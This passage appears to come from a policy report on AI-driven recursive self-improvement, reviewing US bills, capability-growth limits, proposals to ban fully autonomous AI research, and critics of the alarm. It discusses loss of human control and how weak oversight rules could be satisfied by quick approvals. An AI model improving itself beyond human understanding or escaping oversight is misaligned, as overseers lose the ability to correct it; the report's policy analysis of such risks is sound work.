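The SAFE AI Act bears most directly on self-improvement, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. The bill is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

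A limit on capability growth requires a way to measure capability. If regulators measured only the model, a company could stay within the limit while its harnesses made the complete system much more capable. If they measured the complete system, they would need tests that don't quickly become too easy. Timing is also a problem because most of the draft's measures wouldn't start for 18 months. Anthropic reported in June that the length of task that models can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, that length would grow more than twentyfold before the limits took effect.

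Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Approval at that stage comes late for controlling self-improvement, since a company can use a model in its own research long before releasing it. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Separately, the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

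Anthropic's lobbying has drawn criticism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei called for mandatory testing for several risks, including loss of control and automated research. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill the company circulated in the autumn was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

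### Whether to rule out full autonomy

The blog Noahpinion calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate about slowing down AI development. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that making this research fully autonomous is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He is concerned partly about speed, because AI works much faster than people and takes over more of the research as it improves. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

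OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but has written that rapid recursive self-improvement isn't necessarily something to pursue, and that the decision to pursue it must depend on whether people can keep control.

A ban on full autonomy would leave most of the problems with harness loops in place, because people still choose the tasks and start the runs. A company could also satisfy it by having someone approve each new model after a quick look. To be worth much, the rule would have to require that people understand and test the important changes and have the power to reject them.

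Other researchers find the alarm exaggerated or misdirected. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out that for years people have used each generation of models to help write the code for the next. He thinks attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems have brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. The evidence from training contests mostly supports this, although METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that many small improvements can add up to a large speedup. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also includes Mark Riedl and Noah Giansiracusa among the critics.

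Some critics question the motives behind calls to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, their call would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the company winning that race should set the pace for everyone. This is a good argument for independent evaluators and binding rules, but not against slowing down, because a company can profit from a true warning.
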